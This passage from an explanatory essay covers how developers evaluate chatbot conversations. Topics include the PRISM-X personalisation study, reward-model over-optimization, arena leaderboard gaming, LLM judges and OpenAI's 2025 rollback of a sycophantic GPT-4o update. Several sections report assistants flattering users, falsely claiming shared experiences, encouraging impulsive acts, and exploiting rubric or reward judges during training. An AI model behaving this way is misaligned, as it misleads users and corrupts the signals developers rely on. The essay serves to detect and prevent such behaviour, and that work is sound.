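- For the personal model, they also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which the model reads before the prompt. Training minimised α × (DPO loss with the participant's code) + (1 - α) × (DPO loss with a generic code), so the model learned both individual and common preferences.

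Participants talked about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Emotional wellbeing was not in the training data. Each time, they sent one opening message to all four models and chose the best reply. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

| Model | Chosen for the best first reply | Final rating compared with the base model (out of 100) |
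|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | -3.6 |

The odds that Kirk and colleagues estimated imply that people choosing between two first replies would prefer the pooled model to the prompted one about 62% of the time, the personal model to the prompted one about 65% of the time, and the personal model to the pooled one only about 53% of the time. After the full conversations, people rated the personal model 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, and the difference in how often they ranked each first was not statistically significant.

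This doesn't show that prompting is a poor way to personalise in general. The prompted models wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of their penalty, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models. The small personal gain may also be due to the limited data for each person, a problem Chen and colleagues also had.

Gârbacea makes a stronger case for personalisation, citing improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Gârbacea also warns that personalised models could manipulate users or show them only views they already hold, and proposes letting them adapt only within fixed safety limits. PRISM-X suggests that a developer with a few conversations per person gains most by training on a diverse group.

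Some of the improvement came from longer replies, which people may not want in the long run. The pooled and personal models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average than those of the other two models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of people choosing a reply by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the personal model still had a significant one.

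Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. They counted a model as relationship-seeking if it acted like a friend, for instance by claiming to have had similar experiences.

| Trait | Increase after preference training | Rating points per point of the trait, with length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 0.50 | 2.25 |
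| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 |

Multiplying the columns suggests that specificity added about 2.2 rating points, flattery 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These estimates are rough because the second column shows associations rather than effects, but they suggest that people got more useful replies, along with flattery that they rewarded with higher ratings. After a bad presentation, a user might enjoy hearing an assistant say "I've frozen on stage too", even though it's false. The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it can't show how people would feel after months of such replies.

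### How simulated users compared with people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and wishes for an AI. The simulated users gave the four models nearly the same overall scores as people did, but predicted individual participants' preferences poorly.

| Who chose the favourite model | Match with the person's top-ranked model |
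|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The same person, judging by their ratings | 68.8% |

The last row compares ratings and rankings from the same session, so it measures their consistency with each other rather than stability over time. Even by that standard, simulated users fell far short. The order of the models also affected them much more than it affected people. After their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time.

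Models also behaved differently with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users wrote polished messages and flattered the assistant more than people did. Compared with people, they varied least when discussing emotional wellbeing. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but it tended to flatter less when a simulated user did the same. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss how flattery escalates in real conversations. Simulated users are more useful for finding large differences between models than for choosing a tone for one person.

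### Defences and the evidence for them

The usual defence against over-optimization is to penalize the assistant for drifting from the starting model. In the clutter example, suppose the assistant starts by including two things, and the developer subtracts c(n - 2)² from its rubric score when it includes n things. Training then settles at n = 2 + 1/(2c). If c is 0.25, the assistant includes four things, which is ideal. If c is 0.125, it includes six and is no better than when it started. The right value of c depends on how much clutter harms a reply, which the rubric doesn't measure, so the developer has to find it by asking people about the replies.

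Stopping early has the same effect. With a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked on an outside test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the training judge's scores gave no reason to stop. They propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The assistant writes replies while seeing the rubric, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the assistant learns the rubric. The gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

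This measure can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

Using a stronger training judge helps only partly. In the medical experiment, it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring replies every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge is always slightly generous, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap is a sign that the assistant is exploiting the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes other defences, including combining several reward models and leaving out random criteria at each step. Leaving out criteria makes each one harder to exploit but wouldn't add the missing penalty for clutter. *RubricArmor* instead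 proposes repairing the rubric before training.

Length controls target a known bias. Nie and colleagues filtered out comparisons in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, and tracked whether such features were more common in the replies that annotators chose. Adjusting test results for length is also worthwhile, since it revealed a difference between two training methods that looked equal on AlpacaEval. But PRISM's instruction to keep replies within 50 words did not stop models trained on its data from writing longer ones. Length controls also have to allow longer replies for users who want detail.

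Fresh human judgments are the only one of these defences that can reveal a fault nobody anticipated. Before launch, annotators compared each new version of Meta's model with the previous one and preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model's estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%, which overstated the progress even when training was going well. The share of comparisons in which annotators preferred Meta's model to GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

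After launch, the team collected new data for each version and tested each one on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, but with version 12 the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. The developers concluded that they had optimized too hard against the reward model, and they now try to keep its win rate below 65%. The next three versions did better, but these four results are weak evidence for that exact limit. The versions also differed in too many ways to show how much the new data contributed.

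New judgments also don't help when people reward something the developer has decided against. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to flattering models, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering. The developer needs a separate penalty for flattery, and should check that the penalty doesn't also remove the warmth that made "Oh no, in front of everyone" a good reply.

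## Testing whether conversations have improved

Conversations can get worse even as the reward score rises, so the developer has to find out whether people prefer the new assistant. This doesn't require a complete list of criteria, because raters can say which of two assistants they would rather talk to without explaining why. But the developer has to keep influences other than conversation quality out of the comparison.

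### A blind comparison

Suppose a new version of an assistant responds to users' bad news with questions more often and tips less often. Before collecting any judgments, the developer should write down the main question ("Which assistant would you rather talk to?"), how many comparisons to collect, how to count ties, and what win rate would justify a release. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to keep testing until the result looks good.

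The raters should be people who did not supply the training data. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants judge models trained on those participants' earlier ratings. This suited a study of personalisation, but it can't show how much other people would like the models. Raters also shouldn't know which assistant is new. Kirk and colleagues gave the models new labels, such as "Model A", for each topic and shuffled their positions on the screen, so that participants judged them afresh each time.

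Each rater should compare single replies and then whole conversations. When both assistants answer the same message, any difference comes from the replies. Whole conversations can expose repeated faults, such as ending every message with a question, but the rater soon says different things to each assistant, which makes it harder to identify why they prefer one. For example, Kirk and colleagues point out that people might like a model because it writes more, or might draw more text out of a model they already like. Raters also need a way to report technical failures, which affected about 6.7% of the conversations in PRISM-X.

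The developer should repeat some comparisons with the positions swapped, as when collecting training labels. If the new version wins only half the time, the repeats help explain why. If raters choose the same version again in only about half of the repeats, they probably can't tell the versions apart. If they do so in nearly all of them, the versions probably suit different people or situations, and the developer should find out which.

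### How many comparisons to collect

If the new version's true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p)))²/(p - 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of declaring a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. For a win rate of 55%, n is (0.98 + 0.42)²/0.05², or about 780.

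Ten answers from one rater contain less information than ten answers from different people, because someone who likes questions will tend to choose the new version every time. If each rater gives m answers and the correlation between answers from the same rater is c, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m - 1)c. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,490 comparisons from 149 people.

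| True win rate | Independent comparisons | Ten per rater, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 370 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,490 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,320 |

Asking each person for more answers soon stops helping. If each person gives 100 answers, detecting a 55% win rate would take about 8,500 comparisons from 85 people. With fewer than 79 people, no number of comparisons would be enough. Using too few messages causes the same problem. If 1,000 people judge replies to the same 20 messages, the result may depend on those particular messages.

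Small improvements therefore take many comparisons to confirm. Meta's annotators preferred each new version of its chat model by such small margins that a developer would need thousands of comparisons to distinguish most of those margins from zero.

### Adjusting for length and format

Public arenas run blind comparisons on a large scale. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor writes a message, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes. The site uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model.

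LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site adjusts for style by adding features of the replies to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB + g1z1 + g2z2 + ...)))

Here rA and rB are the models' scores, z1 is the difference in length between the replies, and g1 is the effect of length on votes. The other features count headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both replies, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. It then rescales the features to make their effects comparable. The regression estimates the scores and style effects together.

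Length had an effect of 0.249, and no formatting feature had an effect above 0.031. The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Suppose a new assistant beats the old one in 58% of comparisons, and its replies are longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. That win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.32. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.07, or a win rate of about 52%. This is the better estimate of the improvement if the extra words are padding, but if they contain something users need, the adjustment has removed part of the improvement. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate length from quality when the two are correlated. A developer should therefore report both win rates and, if they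 differ much, test versions of the same replies that differ only in length.

Adjusting for tone is riskier because warmth can be part of what makes a reply good. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the method to emoji and sentiment, using a language model to label each chatbot's tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the estimated effects of tone were small once the regression included length, format and the models themselves. The adjustment is useful for finding out which model gives the best answers regardless of tone, but in a test of replies to bad news it would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

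Style effects also vary between uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes in August 2025 that they were different for search than for ordinary chat, so the site stopped adjusting its search rankings for style while it studied the difference. In May 2026, Arena found a new bias in votes collected partway through conversations, which favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier messages. A developer who switches assistants mid-conversation could have this problem too, since the old assistant's next reply will fit better with its earlier messages.

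### Selection and gaming in public arenas

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if the versions are equally good, some will score higher by luck, so publishing the best score exaggerates the model's quality.

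To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher score benefits from noise.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions, but Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. A 100-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and an 11-point advantage to less than 52%.

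A developer who tests several new versions of an assistant and picks the top scorer can mistake luck for improvement. If the developer compares ten new versions with the old assistant 780 times each, and all ten are exactly as good as the old one, the top scorer will win about 52.8% of its comparisons on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again with new raters and report only the second result.

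There are ways besides selection to do well in an arena without building a generally better assistant. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Singh and colleagues found that training a model on arena data more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena messages, but had limited benefits elsewhere. Arena objects that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that rankings built on the Bradley–Terry model can also be deliberately manipulated.

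Arena has responded to some of these problems. Since September 2025 it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also gives each model a range of ranks consistent with the confidence intervals. However, Arena's April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately.

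An arena score from last year may also be a poor baseline. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of almost 1.8 million arena votes, argues that people's standards are rising. A developer should instead have the same raters judge the old and new versions at the same time.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges could make large tests much cheaper, but their agreement with people is only meaningful when compared with how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether replies violated a written criterion. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two expert annotators and an LLM judge labelled what happened to a chatbot's claim after the user disputed it. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students and an LLM judge rated the quality of conversations about health misinformation.

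| Study | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *Ask or Answer* | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.55 |

All three studies use kappa or a similar measure, but their tasks and scales differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The judge did nearly as well as people when applying a definition. It did worse when judging overall quality, even though *Ask or Answer* compared it with the average of three people, which should be easier to match than one person. In that study, people agreed least, both with each other and with the judge, about how well a reply fitted the particular user, which matters a great deal in a reply to bad news.

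People can agree only modestly with each other. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters comparing conversations about dementia care had a kappa of 0.52. On such tasks, a language model judge may predict the majority better than one person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, while a language model matched the majority 72% of the time. If people judge independently and share the same tendencies, 56% agreement means that one person would match the majority of even a very large panel at most 67% of the time.

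Other results are less encouraging. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to create conversations and had models write alternatives to individual messages. Five people judged how closely each alternative matched the writer's version in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. Single LLM judges were unreliable, although combining several signals improved the correlation with the human judgments by about 30%. "What happened?" could be an excellent reply even if the writer chose something else, so similarity to the writer's version is an imperfect measure of quality.

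A judge can also be biased despite high agreement with people. Suppose two assistants are equally good and the judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons. If its mistakes favour each assistant equally, both will have a win rate of 50%. If they all favour the new assistant, perhaps because it writes longer replies, the new assistant's win rate will be 65%. Collecting 10,000 more verdicts would narrow the margin of error around that figure but wouldn't remove the bias.

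The developer can check for this by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs and comparing how often the judge errs in each direction. The judge should also be independent of the training signal. Since July 2026, Arena has offered rankings by reward models trained on its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. An assistant trained on similar votes could exploit the same spurious features and rank too high. Simulated users don't avoid these problems, because they also predict individual preferences poorly.

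### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update had passed most of OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

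The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

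OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of good results, despite misgivings its testers could not fully explain. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It now calls the launch "the wrong call" and says the testers had noticed something that did not show up in its measurements.

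### What weight to give an unexplained objection

One failure doesn't show that developers should always follow their testers. How much weight to give testers' judgment depends on their track record, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the tests miss, and a tester objects to 60% of these updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the tester would object to 60 faulty ones and 135 sound ones, so an update the tester objects to would have a 31% chance of a serious fault. If two testers object independently, the chance rises to 64%. With these numbers, one objection isn't enough to reject an update, but it's a good reason to delay the launch while someone investigates. A week's delay usually does less harm than giving a harmful update to hundreds of millions of people.

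To make their objections useful, testers should record them before they see any results or talk to each other. The record should include the version, the conversation, the message where something began to feel wrong, how strongly the tester felt it, and what the tester expects users to complain about. It is safer to ask for the message before asking for a reason, since people who try to explain a feeling may talk themselves out of it. After the launch, the developer should add which problems appeared, to learn whose objections predict them.

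The developer can then use blind pairs to check whether the tester is reacting to the update or to knowing that something has changed. If the tester picks the new version as the one that feels off in 16 of 20 pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance. The developer can look for what those replies have in common, write pairs that differ in that feature, and show them to other people. Such pairs might have revealed the problem with GPT-4o if one reply had agreed with a user's bad decision and the other had questioned it.

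Sometimes the investigation will show that the tester has unusual taste. Critics and professional writers often prefer different stories than general readers do, and experts on conversation may differ from users in the same way. If the tester can tell the versions apart but users who have thought about the difference don't mind it, the developer can reasonably launch.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI made these commitments in two accounts published within a week of the rollback, so they describe its plans, not its later decisions. The scores that Guo and Wolfe published in 2026 measure how well later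 models followed OpenAI's written Model Spec, but not whether a tester's unexplained objection ever delayed one of them. Outsiders could judge this better if OpenAI published how many launches such objections had delayed and what it found.

### Immediate liking and later outcomes

The users in OpenAI's A/B test may have truly enjoyed the update. It is harder to judge whether a conversation is good if someone likes it now but is worse off later.

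Immediate and later judgments can differ even for simple choices. The students who analysed their reasons, for example, became less satisfied with their posters over the next few weeks. The eight people in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* also revised some of their ratings of AI replies within two weeks. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rewarded flattery and friend-like behaviour, but the paper cites 2026 research that found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to help others, and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can create emotional attachment.

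How much people use an assistant is a poor substitute for asking them what they think of it. In PRISM-X, ratings and the amounts people said they would pay identified the same favourite model 72% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model people addressed first and how much they wrote, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone may write more because they enjoy the conversation, the assistant keeps misunderstanding them, or they have come to depend on it.

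To measure later outcomes, a developer can randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version for several weeks. At the end, the developer asks users whether they are satisfied with what came of their conversations, and how they are doing in areas the assistant might affect, such as loneliness. Each user has to stay on one version, because someone who switches can't tell which one helped. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 people in each group. The developer also has to follow up with people who stop using the assistant, since those it served worst may be the first to leave.

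Later judgments also have problems. How a user's week goes depends mostly on things other than a chatbot, and someone who has become dependent on an assistant may report being very satisfied with it. Measuring wellbeing avoids relying on satisfaction alone, but it requires the developer to decide what counts as a good life for the user. And a silly ten-minute conversation shouldn't have to benefit the user a month later to count as good, if silly conversation is what they wanted.

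Which judgment should count therefore depends on what the user came for. Immediate liking is the better measure of pace, humour and the warmth of a greeting, because there the user wants the experience itself. Later judgments should count for more when someone acts on advice, makes a decision or turns to the assistant for emotional support. After the bad presentation, a user may enjoy hearing "Your audience just didn't deserve you" more than being asked what happened. If users who hear this kind of reassurance prepare no better for the next presentation and later wish the assistant had been franker, the developer shouldn't count their first reaction as evidence of quality.

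The developer can set a limit in advance on how much worse a new version may make later outcomes, reject any version that exceeds it, and use people's immediate preferences to choose among the rest. Users still decide which assistant is more pleasant to talk to, but a version can't be chosen for pleasing them in ways they later regret.
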